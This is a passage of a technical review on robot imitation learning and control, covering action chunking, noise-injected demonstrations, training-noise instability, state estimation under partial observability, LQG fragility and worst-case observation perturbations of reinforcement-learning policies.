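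Two popular methods do not meet the conditions for simple policies. A diffusion policy generates each action by refining random noise, so its randomness can depend on the state. Action chunking executes several actions from one observation, so most actions depend on an earlier state. Simchowitz and colleagues tested both on a four-dimensional version of their construction, with 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. Plain cloning accumulated large errors, and these grew during training even as the loss on held-out data improved. Diffusion policies did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time did better still, with no exponential growth in error. Purely random actions did badly at first but ended with smaller errors than any learned policy, because the uncontrolled system damps disturbances.

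### Why executing several actions at once can help

Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit of chunking through the stability of the system under open-loop control, which means executing actions without looking at new observations. The one-number example shows the mechanism. Suppose the learner still responds with $u = 0.6x$, but predicts a whole chunk of actions on the assumption that $x$ halves at each step, as it does in the demonstrations. From an observation $x_0$ it predicts $0.6x_0$, $0.3x_0$, $0.15x_0$ and so on. If the robot executes these without looking again, the true state after $k$ steps is

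$$x_k = 0.5^k\,(1 + 1.2k)\,x_0.$$

With chunks of one action, the loop multiplies $x$ by 1.1, as before. With chunks of two it multiplies $x$ by 0.85, with chunks of four by 0.36, and with chunks of eight by 0.04. The learner's first action is still just as wrong, but longer chunks give the system time to damp the error before the policy reacts to it.

Their theorem generalises this. Suppose the system is incrementally stable in open loop, with differences shrinking by a factor $\rho$ per step, and the learned policy is stable in some simulated model, which may be quite wrong. The chunked policy is then stable on the real system if the chunk length $\ell$ satisfies

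$$\ell > \frac{\ln K}{\ln(1/\rho)},$$

where $K$ is a polynomial in the steepness of the policy and the constant $C$ from the definition of incremental stability. The total error is then at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the episode. Because of the logarithm, fairly short chunks can be enough. Predicting a long chunk doesn't help if the robot executes only the first action before predicting again.

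Zhang and colleagues checked this on a six-dimensional version of the hard construction, using 100 demonstrations of 64 steps. They trained policies with chunks of 1 to 16 actions, and all had a training error of at most $10^{-6}$. The frequent feedback that comes with short chunks still led to exponential growth, and using longer chunks prevented it.

They also used "tool hang", a simulated assembly task from the robomimic benchmark that requires precise insertion. Their expert was a trained network that saw the full state and always acted the same way in the same state, so hidden information and human habits could not explain the results. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, even with the same network, but success fell again when chunks became too long.

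The explanation depends on open-loop stability. Robot arms are often nearly open-loop stable when the policy commands hand positions, because a fast low-level controller drives the arm to each position. The simulated cheetah has no such controller, and chunking failed badly on it.

### Tests on harder tasks and a real arm

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with alternatives that still choose a new action at every step. One acts on the observation from a fixed number of steps ago. Another picks the delay at random at each step, which amounts to choosing among the actions that recent chunks predicted for that moment. The paper also tests a combination of several chunking policies trained from different random initialisations. The table gives each method's success rate in per cent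 at its best chunk length or delay.

| Simulated tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Several chunking policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
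| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

Chunking clearly helps, but random delays help nearly as much, so uninterrupted execution doesn't seem essential. Lazzati and colleagues argue that older observations are useful because the robot had drifted less from the demonstrations when it made them. They prove that a fixed delay and a chunk have the same worst-case bound on compounding error. For smooth systems in which one step of the physics doesn't enlarge small differences, errors over $H$ steps can grow as $2^H$ for a policy that acts on the current state, but at most in proportion to $(k+1)^{H/k}$ with chunks or delays of $k$ steps. With $H = 100$ and $k = 10$, the factor falls from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{10}$.

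A one-step delay also stabilizes the one-number example, because the learner's action becomes $0.3x_{t-1}$ and the loop becomes $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.3x_{t-1}$, which is stable. Both methods weaken the feedback that caused the instability, so these results are consistent with a stability explanation. They do contradict the claim that the robot must execute whole chunks without using new observations.

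Some of the benefit is unrelated to stability. People opening a drawer in the simulation tended to pause for several steps at the handle. A policy whose only input is the current observation has no record of how long it has waited, so at each step it predicts "wait" or "move" with some probability. Policies with chunks or delays can reproduce the pause. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the benefit to averaging over many learned relations between past observations and present actions, much as a group of separately trained networks would. Combining separately trained networks did produce large gains, which supports this explanation.

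A repeat of the comparison on a real Franka arm used 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks: putting a carrot in a bowl, taking bread out of a toaster and putting sushi in a cup. The policy that acted one step at a time did poorly. A fixed delay closed much of the gap with chunking, and random delays did as well as chunking or better. Each success rate comes from 50 trials, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

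The fixed-delay result also held in simulation for π0.5, a large vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. But these tests all ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delays alone no longer performed as well as chunking, and the policies needed short chunks of about five actions.

A more direct test is to measure whether the system damps errors. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, did this for twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Starting from many states in each task, Goyal disturbed one action by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and fitted an exponential rate to the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs over 24 steps. In a second version, the policy chose a new action at every step after the disturbance,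 with the same random numbers in both runs. If the estimate was precise enough, a state counted as stable when the fitted gap at least halved over the 24 steps and as unstable when it at least doubled.

In open loop, at most 5.5% of states in any task were stable, between 3% and 31% were unstable, and most were neither. Replanning didn't help much, since only 3 to 88 states per task were stable and hundreds were not. Replanning turned a growing error into a shrinking one in almost no states. The tests included GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose robot model from NVIDIA, so the problem isn't limited to small networks trained on one task.

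The result depends heavily on the length of the measurement. When Goyal fitted the rate over eight steps instead of 24, the unstable share on a simple lifting task rose from 21% to 70%. The gap between the two runs typically widened quickly and then levelled off. Some of the initial growth is unavoidable, because the runs start from the same state and the arm needs time to respond to the wrong command. The constant $C$ in the definition of incremental stability allows for this.

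The plateau afterwards is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Errors could be shrinking by less than about 3% per step, which would not meet the test's threshold for stability. But at 2% per step, $1/\ln(1/\rho)$ is about 50 steps, and the theorem multiplies this by another logarithm, so it would probably require chunks far longer than those in use. Rapid damping within each chunk is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that chunking works on these tasks.

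An error that plateaus is also much better than one that grows exponentially, because errors that persist without growing add up over an episode instead of multiplying. Lazzati and colleagues note that when a policy commands absolute positions and the arm reaches them almost at once, compounding error grows only as $H^2$, or $H^2/k$ with chunks or delays.

### The price of chunking

A policy can't respond to anything that happens while the robot executes a chunk. Zhang and colleagues point out that executing 32 actions at 20 per second means about one and a half seconds without feedback. On the Franka arm, chunks of ten actions at 15 per second last two thirds of a second. If someone reaches into that arm's workspace just after an observation, a hand moving at one metre per second travels about 67 centimetres before the policy can react, although a separate safety system might stop the arm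 sooner.

A fixed delay has a similar drawback, since a policy that always acts on an observation five steps old reacts a third of a second late at that rate. With random delays, the policy sometimes acts on the latest observation, so its first response can come sooner, though later actions may again rely on older observations.

Goyal's results suggest that more frequent observations rarely help these policies correct their own small errors. Less frequent observations could still be unsafe, because the measurements didn't include a person entering the scene or an object slipping out of the gripper.

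Consecutive chunks can also join poorly. Nomura, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Action Chunking via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning*, report visible vibration on real hardware, with the arm repeatedly hitting its velocity limit. They represent each chunk as a smooth curve and make it pass through the previous chunk's last commanded action. This correction needs no retraining, and they tested the method on a real two-armed robot. It addresses the jerkiness but not the delay in reacting.

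### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Chunking doesn't help with a system that is unstable without feedback, such as a walking robot. For these systems, Zhang and colleagues change how they collect demonstrations. While the expert controls the robot, software adds random noise to each action before the robot executes it, but records the action that the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the recording shows how the expert recovers.

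In the one-number example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would spread $x$ roughly 0.12 either side of zero. A slope error of 0.6 would then cause typical action errors of 0.07 instead of at most 0.0006, and training would correct the slope.

The noise does not have to cover every direction of the state space. A learner's action errors enter the system the same way the noise does, so both push the state in the same directions, and furthest where the loop amplifies them most. The demonstrations therefore include examples in the directions where the learner's errors push the state furthest. Zhang and colleagues prove that with noise of size $\sigma$, if the expert's loop is stable and the physics and policies are smooth, the error over $T$ steps is at most proportional to $T/\sigma^2$ times the training error, so the bound grows linearly with $T$ instead of exponentially.

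The proof uses an equal mixture of noisy and clean episodes. Noise alone can leave a gap around the expert's normal path, because random points in many dimensions rarely fall near the centre. In a 20-dimensional ball, only about one in a million uniformly drawn points lies within half a radius of the centre. A policy could therefore fit all the noisy data and still be wrong on the normal path.

The tests used the simulated cheetah and humanoid, with trained networks as experts and episodes of 300 steps. On the cheetah, enough noise improved the return about as much as two established methods, DAgger and DART, which collect data over several rounds. In DAgger, the expert chooses actions for states that the learner has reached, while DART repeatedly adjusts the noise to match the learner's errors. Adding noise once is simpler because the learner never has to run during data collection.

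The largest noise on the cheetah changed each component of the action by about 0.4, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The policy still improved if the recording contained the intended actions, but failed badly if it contained the noisy ones. The share of clean episodes made little difference once there were enough noisy episodes.

These results are encouraging because ground contact breaks the theorem's smoothness assumption. However, the humanoid sometimes fell during data collection, and the researchers limited the noise so that episodes kept about 80% of their full length. On a real humanoid, such falls could damage the robot or injure someone nearby. Zhang and colleagues also caution that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous work.

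### Butterfly effects of training noise

Even with plentiful data, the outcome of cloning can depend on randomness in training. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so the weights never move in exactly the ideal direction. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) examines how these small random errors affect the return.

The researchers made the task as easy as they could. The expert was a SAC policy trained for three million steps, and it provided 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The physics and the expert were deterministic, and the learner could use the same type of network as the expert. For the two-legged walker, the cloning loss on held-out data fell smoothly, but the return varied widely between checkpoints and sometimes between consecutive updates. When the researchers moved a good policy's weights by small steps in two random update directions,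 the loss changed almost linearly, but the return formed a jagged, fractal-like surface. Results were similar for the other robots they tried, including a hopper and a humanoid.

Block and colleagues tested 278 variations of the training set-up to find what would stop the swings. Larger networks, different architectures and standard regularisation didn't stop them. Neither did an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, so too little data can't be the cause. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate helped, but made training much slower or more compute-intensive. Since both reduce the randomness of the updates, they concluded that the closed loop was amplifying this randomness, and named the effect gradient variance amplification.

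The cheapest effective remedy was to average the weights during training. Alongside the current weights $\theta_t$, the computer keeps a running average

$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t,$$

and engineers use $\bar\theta_t$ as the policy. With $\beta = 0.999$, for example, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, so most of the random differences cancel. Block and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the swings across tasks and architectures, with essentially no downside.

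A steadier policy lay close to an erratic one, as in Rahn and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning. Engineers can't tell from the held-out loss whether a cloned policy is steady or erratic, so they have to run each candidate, which on a real robot takes time and risks damage.

Averaging the checkpoints removes the random part of their error but not the part they share, such as mistakes in situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

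## What changes when the policy acts on an estimate of the state?

When a policy acts on an estimate, each error in the estimate becomes an error in the action, which the closed loop may amplify. Two policies that stabilise a system when given its exact state can behave very differently with the same imperfect sensor. The harm also depends on the kind of error and on whether earlier observations can correct it.

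### Five kinds of uncertainty

| Kind | Example on the cart-pole | Effect of averaging readings over time |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The measured angle jitters by a tenth of a degree | Removes most of it, if the errors are independent |
| Constant bias | The angle sensor sits half a degree off | None |
| Delay | Each camera image arrives 40 milliseconds late | Adds more delay |
| Missing variable | The camera shows positions but not velocities | None, but comparing successive readings can recover it |
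| Hidden condition | The pole is heavier than in training | None, but the response to known pushes can reveal it |

Averaging 25 independent readings reduces the noise fivefold, but real errors are often not independent. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), a study of simulated manipulation, notes that real perception errors depend on the viewpoint, the object's pose and whatever blocks the view. If each error retains 90% of the previous one, averaging 25 readings reduces the noise by only about 30%. The average also lags behind the current state, by about a quarter of a second at 50 readings per second.

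A policy can estimate a missing velocity by subtracting the previous position from the current one and dividing by the time between them, but this magnifies noise. With independent position errors of 1 millimetre and 50 readings per second, the typical velocity error is 71 millimetres per second. *From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation* (2026) reports on a learned controller that used this kind of subtraction in simulation. The controller completed every task with noise of up to 0.0001 but failed the hardest one at 0.001, and the subtraction was the part most sensitive to noise. Smoothing the velocity would help but would add some delay.

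Hidden conditions are harder to identify when the sensors are also biased. A cart that always seems to roll left may be on a tilted rail, or its position sensor may be drifting. Classical adaptive controllers adjust their own parameters while they run, and *Physical AI* warns that sensor bias can make those parameters drift.

### Beliefs, estimators and memory

A task is partially observable if the same observation can come from different states. A photograph of an upright pole, for example, doesn't show whether the pole is falling left or right. A policy that uses only this photograph must choose the same action in both cases.

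The most complete summary of the past is a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the system might be in. After action $a_t$ and observation $o_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b_t$ to

$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; P(o_{t+1}\mid s')\int P(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)\,ds.$$

The integral gives the forecast of the system's current state, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter computes the result exactly. If the forecast has variance $P$ and the sensor noise has variance $R$, the filter moves the estimate a fraction $P/(P+R)$ of the way from the forecast to the reading. With typical errors of 2 millimetres in the forecast and 1 millimetre in the reading, it moves the estimate 80% of the way, and the new estimate has a typical error of 0.9 millimetres.

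State estimators often pass only a single best guess to the policy. In a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, this doesn't reduce performance, because the best controller combines the best estimator with the best full-state policy, but performance can suffer badly in other tasks. For example, if a robot's belief about a doorway's position is split between its left and its right, the average of the two positions is on the wall between them.

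The alternative is to give the policy a memory and let training determine how to use it. Some policies receive a fixed number of past observations. Recurrent policies compress the past into internal numbers that the network updates at every step. In *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning*, Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025) cite a theorem by Floris Takens as a reason to expect memory to work even when the system is chaotic. According to the theorem, a long enough series of delayed readings of a single variable can reconstruct a chaotic system's region of motion.

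A short memory can be enough if the sensor is usually right. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi et al., 2025) analyses a model with finitely many states, in which each observation reveals the state with probability $1-\delta$ and can otherwise show anything. The paper proves that the error from using only the last $L$ observations is at most proportional to $(8\delta)^{L/2}$. With $\delta = 0.01$, each additional observation cuts this bound by 72%.

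### How feedback amplifies an estimation error

A system with one number shows why the policy matters as much as the sensor. Let

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,(x_t + e_t),$$

where the estimation error $e_t$ is never larger than $\varepsilon$. Substituting the policy gives $x_{t+1} = (a-k)\,x_t - k\,e_t$. Each step multiplies the old deviation by $a-k$ and adds at most $|k|\varepsilon$. If $|a-k|<1$, summing the geometric series gives the long-run bound

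$$|x| \;\le\; \frac{|k|\,\varepsilon}{1-|a-k|}.$$

Suppose $a = 1.2$, so the system is unstable without control, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Both $k = 1.0$ and $k = 2.1$ stabilise it when the policy acts on the exact state. With estimation errors, the bound is 0.0125 for $k = 1.0$ and 0.21 for $k = 2.1$, almost 17 times as large.

The best value of $k$ depends on the kind of error. The table's middle three columns give the long-run deviation of $x$ as a multiple of the error (standard deviations for random noise). The last column assumes exact readings that arrive one step late.

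| $k$ | Independent random noise | Constant bias | Worst case | One step of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.66 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Stable |
| 1.0 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Oscillates without dying out |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Unstable |
| 2.1 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 21 | Unstable |

Gentle feedback works best under random noise and delay but nearly doubles the effect of a bias compared with $k = 1.0$. The steepest policy has the smallest error under a constant bias and by far the largest when the error changes sign at every step. Testing a policy with only one kind of error can therefore be misleading. A policy given $a$ and its own last action could compensate for the delay by calculating the present state from the old reading, but each step of delay would multiply the reading's error by 1.2.

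When a network estimates the state from camera images, its error usually has no fixed limit, because the network becomes less accurate as the robot moves away from its training data. If the error can be as large as $\varepsilon + c|x|$, the bound holds only if $|a-k| + |k|c < 1$. This means $c$ must be below 0.8 for $k = 1.0$ and below 0.048 for $k = 2.1$. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) derives a more general condition under which the loop stays close enough to the training data for the perception errors to remain bounded.

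In a loop with a positive Lyapunov exponent, old errors grow instead of fading. Suppose that each measurement error shifts the next state by up to $d$. Compared with a run in which the policy receives the exact state, the gap after $t$ steps can reach roughly

$$d\,\frac{e^{\lambda t}-1}{e^{\lambda}-1}$$

until it is as large as the region of motion. For Dreamer V3's walker, repeated errors of 0.0001 can open a gap of one in about 46 steps, even if the first measurement is perfect, compared with 57 steps for a single error at the start. Knowing the starting state exactly therefore doesn't help much if later readings are noisy. An estimator may still track the robot's present state, because new readings keep correcting it, but it can't forecast the motion much further ahead.

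### Optimal estimation can remove the safety margin

Control engineers learned in the 1970s that adding a good estimator to a good controller can produce a fragile loop. The linear-quadratic regulator is the feedback rule that minimises a quadratic cost of state errors and control effort in a linear system. If it has the full state and controls one motor, the loop remains stable when the motor delivers at least half the commanded force, with no upper limit (its gain margin). It also tolerates a phase lag of up to 60 degrees (its phase margin).

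Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins remain when the regulator acts on an optimal estimate from a Kalman filter. The abstract consists of three words: "There are none." The counterexample has two state variables, only one of which the sensor measures:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Here the dots denote rates of change, $w$ is a disturbance and $v$ is sensor noise. The optimal feedback has strength $f$, which increases with the cost of state errors, and the optimal filter has strength $d$, which increases with the expected disturbances. If the motor delivers $m$ times the commanded force, stability requires

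$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{fd}.$$

The designer can make $f$ and $d$ arbitrarily large, so the margin can be arbitrarily small. *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the algebra and gives an example with $f = d = 10{,}000$, where a motor that is stronger by one part in a million makes the loop unstable. The filter predicts the effect of each command from the motor's nominal strength, so a small error in that strength causes an error in the estimate, and therefore in the next command.

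The margins are poor even with moderate settings. According to calculations in *doyle counterexample*, the loop with the estimator has a phase margin of 9 degrees and becomes unstable if the motor is 6% too strong or 8% too weak. With the full state, the loop has a phase margin of 61.8 degrees and no upper limit on the motor's strength. A simple PID controller, which responds to an error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, also has no upper limit and has a phase margin of 46 degrees, although it tolerates less delay. The fragility therefore comes from optimising average cost for one exact model, and isn't inevitable when a state variable is hidden.

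Learning algorithms that optimise an average can have the same weakness. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier result that ordinary gradient descent also finds controllers with poor margins on Doyle's system. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves a related trade-off for learned perception. An estimator that is as accurate as possible under the noise in its training data tends to do poorly when the real sensor's noise differs. More varied training data makes the estimator more robust but less accurate under normal conditions.

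### Limits that no policy can overcome

Xu and colleagues tested how such limits affect learned policies, using a simulated cart-pole and a camera. They hid up to 30% of the pole's length, starting from the top, and gave the policy the position of the highest visible point. The policy had to keep the pole up for 500 steps, or ten seconds.

Hiding the top makes the task harder because a policy that held the visible point perfectly still would let the hidden part above it topple. Let $p$ be the factor by which the fall of the whole pole grows per step without control, and $q$ the corresponding factor for a pole as long as the hidden part. For small tilts, every controller that keeps the pole up must amplify some pattern of sensor noise by at least

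$$\left|\frac{pq-1}{p-q}\right|.$$

The researchers trained SAC policies with a memory of 200 readings. Some policies received the exact position of the visible point, and others received a neural network's estimate of it from depth or colour images. The estimate's typical error was 0.03% of the position's range with depth images and 0.25% with colour images. For a fully visible pole, that is roughly half a millimetre with depth images and four millimetres with colour images. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which the pole stayed up. The second column comes from applying the formula to the dimensions of the simulated cart-pole.

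| Visible part of the pole | Minimum noise amplification | Exact position | Depth images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 100 | 69 | 0 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noise and missing information did much more harm together than separately. Hiding a fifth of the pole did no harm when the position was exact, and 58% of trials still succeeded with colour images alone, but none succeeded when hiding part of the pole was combined with using colour images.

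Noise amplification can't explain the failures in the last row with exact positions, because those positions had no noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that when the task is this hard, only nearly optimal policies earn enough reward to guide learning. Training also took longer as the visible part shrank and the images got worse. A group of robust controllers fitted to recorded data did worse than SAC, with at most 76% success. They balanced small tilts perfectly but failed almost immediately at larger ones.

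Training can also be slow because estimates of how to improve the policy are noisy. *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (2022) proves that this noise is unavoidable when a system's measurements barely respond to its commands, whatever form the policy takes. In some systems, the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) calculate an upper limit on the reward any policy can achieve, even with unlimited memory and computation, in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*. For a single decision, the limit depends on how much information the sensor gives about the state and how well the robot could do without the sensor. For example, if the best choice without the sensor succeeds half the time and the sensor provides a tenth of a bit of information, no policy can succeed more than about 68% of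 the time.

They applied this to a simulated robot that had to choose a path between six randomly placed obstacles. With a distance sensor that measured along five rays, no policy could avoid a collision more than 79% of the time (at 95% confidence). A trained network with 50 rays avoided collisions about 86% of the time, which no improvement in training could achieve with five rays. Calculating this limit requires an accurate model of the sensor's errors, which engineers may not have for a camera in a new building.

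### Learning from a teacher with the full state

A simulator contains the exact state, so training can use information that the robot will not have once it is deployed. Engineers first train a teacher policy on the full state, then train a student policy to predict the teacher's actions from sensor observations. This separates learning to act from learning to interpret the sensors.

When several states fit the student's observations, the student can at best learn a compromise between the teacher's actions in those states. If the teacher passes an obstacle on the left in one such state and on the right in another, a student that averages the two will hit it. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) analyses this problem, which arises when the teacher's actions differ greatly between such states. A teacher also never demonstrates how to gather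 information. For example, if it always has the exact position of a cup, it has no reason to turn the camera to look for it.

Song and colleagues compared students, which learn from a teacher policy, with policies trained directly with reinforcement learning. They tested both on a running walker, a walking humanoid and a walking dog in the DeepMind Control Suite, and gave both the last three observations. Without random disturbances, students trained with DAgger, where the teacher also labels states that the student reaches, matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on every task and learned faster. Students trained only on recordings of the teacher did well on the walker but not on the humanoid or the dog.

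The students lost this advantage when the researchers added random noise to the motors. At higher noise levels, direct reinforcement learning did better, and it sometimes benefited from a longer series of observations, which did not help the students. Song and colleagues prove that such a gap can arise in the simple model described earlier. If the physics is deterministic, successive observations narrow down the state, and the student's total loss from uncertainty about the state stays small however long the episode. If the physics changes the state at random, old observations give little information about the present state, and the student's errors can add up at every step.

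Chaotic systems fall between these two cases. Their physics is deterministic, but it spreads nearby possible states apart, which cannot happen in the same way in a model with finitely many states. The proof therefore does not show how well a student would do in a chaotic loop.

Students that had to cope with motor noise of 0.2 did better with teachers trained at higher noise than with teachers trained at 0.2, by a large amount on the humanoid and a small amount on the dog. The benefit disappeared without motor noise. Song and colleagues attribute the benefit to smoothness, since a teacher that acts similarly in similar states is easier to imitate when the state is uncertain. This fits the one-number example, where a steep policy turned small estimation errors into large deviations.

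### Imitation from four sensors

*Provable imitation learning for control of instability in partially-observed Vlasov–Poisson equations* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) applies the teacher–student method to a simulated plasma, a gas of charged particles. The state consists of about a million numbers giving the number of particles at each position and velocity. The teacher calculates the electric field from the full state and cancels it. The student receives only the density at four points, with a history of 50 readings.

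The history matters because the plasma starts with two superimposed waves, one with a single cycle across the domain and one with five. At four evenly spaced sensors, a five-cycle wave produces the same readings as a one-cycle wave. A policy can tell them apart only by how they change over time.

Xia and colleagues prove a bound on the energy of the electric field, which measures how unstable the plasma is:

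$$\text{energy at time } t \;\le\; c_1 e^{-c_2 t} + c_3(t)\,\big(\text{observation error} + \text{sampling error}\big).$$

The first term is the decay that the teacher achieves. The observation error is the smallest average squared difference from the teacher's actions that any policy of the chosen type can reach with these sensors. More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but not the observation error, so the sensors limit how small the bound can get. The factor $c_3(t)$ may grow exponentially with time, and the researchers do not know whether this is avoidable.

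How much history the policy should use depends on how noisy the sensors are and how fast the field changes. Averaging over $k$ readings divides the variance of the noise by $k$, but the oldest readings describe a field that has since changed.

In the simulations, a controller that used only the four current readings lost control at about time 40. The learned student policy kept the plasma stable until about time 70 with exact readings and about time 50 with noisy ones. It delayed the instability, but the instability still returned before the simulation ended at time 80, which is consistent with a bound that grows with time.

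### Combining reinforcement learning with an estimator

Ozan and colleagues kept the estimator separate from the policy. They estimated the state with data assimilation, which weather forecasters use to correct a running simulation with new measurements, and trained the policy on the corrected state. A recurrent policy is harder to train because it has to learn estimation and control at the same time.

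Their test system was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard one-dimensional model of chaotic flow. The simulation had 64 grid points, and the policy could push the flow at eight places to bring it to rest. They first trained a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm directly on the sensor readings. It failed with fewer than eight sensors. With all 64, it worked with noise of up to 5% but not 10%.

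The combined method runs 50 copies of an approximate model from slightly different states.

1. Between measurements, each copy forecasts the flow under the same actions as the real system. The spread of the copies shows how uncertain the forecast is.
2. When readings arrive, an ensemble Kalman filter moves each copy towards them, by more where the copies disagree and by less where the sensors are noisy.
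3. The policy receives the average of the copies and chooses the next action.

With only three sensors, 10% noise and one set of readings every ten steps, the policy earned about as much reward as one trained on exact readings from all 64 points. This worked with both a coarser version of the equation and a model learned from data. Increasing the number of copies from 10 to 50 improved the average return by about 50%, while going from 50 to 100 added only about 5%. More chaotic versions of the flow needed more sensors and more places to push.

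The combined method had an advantage in the comparison because it used a model of the flow, while the standard algorithm had neither a model nor a memory. So the experiment doesn't show that a separate estimator is better than a recurrent policy. The learned model also needed recordings of the complete state, which may be available in a simulator but not in a real flow.

The measurements were frequent compared with how fast errors grow in this flow. Without control, small errors take about 500 steps to grow by a factor of $e$, so they grow by only 2% in the ten steps between measurements. At the walker's rate of 0.16 per step, they would grow fivefold in those ten steps. However, an estimator applies the robot's actual actions to its model, so the relevant rate for a walker is how fast errors grow when the same actions are replayed, which Young and Pugeault did not measure. Foot contacts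 would also add sudden changes that the flow doesn't have.

The filter also assumes that the sensor noise averages to zero. If every sensor read slightly too high, the copies would converge on a wrong state, and the policy would receive no sign of the error.

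## How much do noisy or false observations degrade learned policies?

Small random errors often reduce a learned policy's return only slightly, but errors of the same size can remove most of it if each one pushes the robot in a harmful direction. Policies can also fail when a camera, an object or the robot's starting pose differs from training. Most of the measurements come from simulation, but one of the clearest tests used a real four-legged robot.

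### Worst-case errors

The first worst-case tests used video games. In 2017, Huang and colleagues slightly altered the images that game-playing policies received, using the networks' derivatives to choose harmful changes. Kos and Song used a learned estimate of future reward to guide the search for harmful changes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes these attacks and defines the general problem.

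Let $B(s)$ be the set of observations that the policy might receive in state $s$, for example every observation within $\varepsilon$ of $s$ in each of its numbers. An imaginary adversary picks one observation $\hat s$ from this set, the policy acts on it, and the physics continues from the true state. The worst-case return $\tilde V$ then satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[\,r + \gamma\,\tilde V(s')\,\big],$$

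where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next true state. For a fixed policy, this equation has exactly one solution. The adversary doesn't have to be a person. It can stand for the most harmful sequence of errors that a sensor of known accuracy could produce.

Solving the equation exactly is impractical for a robot with many state variables, so researchers approximate the solution. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains a second network by reinforcement learning to find the false observations that reduce the policy's return the most.

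The policy that earns the most reward with accurate observations can be the worst one when an attacker falsifies them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give an example with three states in which this policy earns nothing under worst-case errors, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward because it ignores the observations.

### Random noise is a poor guide to the worst case

The same researchers attacked PPO policies for three simulated robots by changing each number in the normalised observation by up to 0.05 for the walker and 0.075 for the other two. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes. The fourth column is for an attack that changes the action as much as possible at every step, and the last column is for the strongest of five attacks.

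| Robot | No error | Random noise | Largest change in action | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 734 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 884 |

Random noise reduced the hopper's return by 8% and the walker's by 3%. The humanoid's return rose, perhaps because a few of its noise-free episodes went badly (the standard deviation of returns across those noise-free episodes was over 1,000). The strongest attack reduced each robot's return by about 80%.

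Adversarial errors do more damage than random ones partly because random errors tend to cancel. Suppose an action depends equally on $n$ observed numbers, each wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. If all the errors push the action the same way, their combined effect is proportional to $n\varepsilon$. If the errors are independent and uniformly random, their typical effect is proportional to only $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. The worst case is therefore $\sqrt{3n}$ times larger, which is about 7 times for the walker's 17 observed numbers and 34 times for the humanoid's 376. Random errors also tend to cancel from one step to the next, while an adversary can keep pushing in the same direction.

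The walker's results also show that behaviour that looks harmless in one step can be unsafe over an episode. An attack that changed the walker's action as much as possible at each step reduced the return by only 3%. The strongest attack first learned how good each action was in the long run, then chose observation errors that led to bad actions. It did far more damage, although its changes to the actions were no larger, assuming the first attack found the largest possible ones.

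There is a theorem that links the two, but it is too weak to help much. In the version that Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) prove in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the expected loss from worst-case errors is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D.$$

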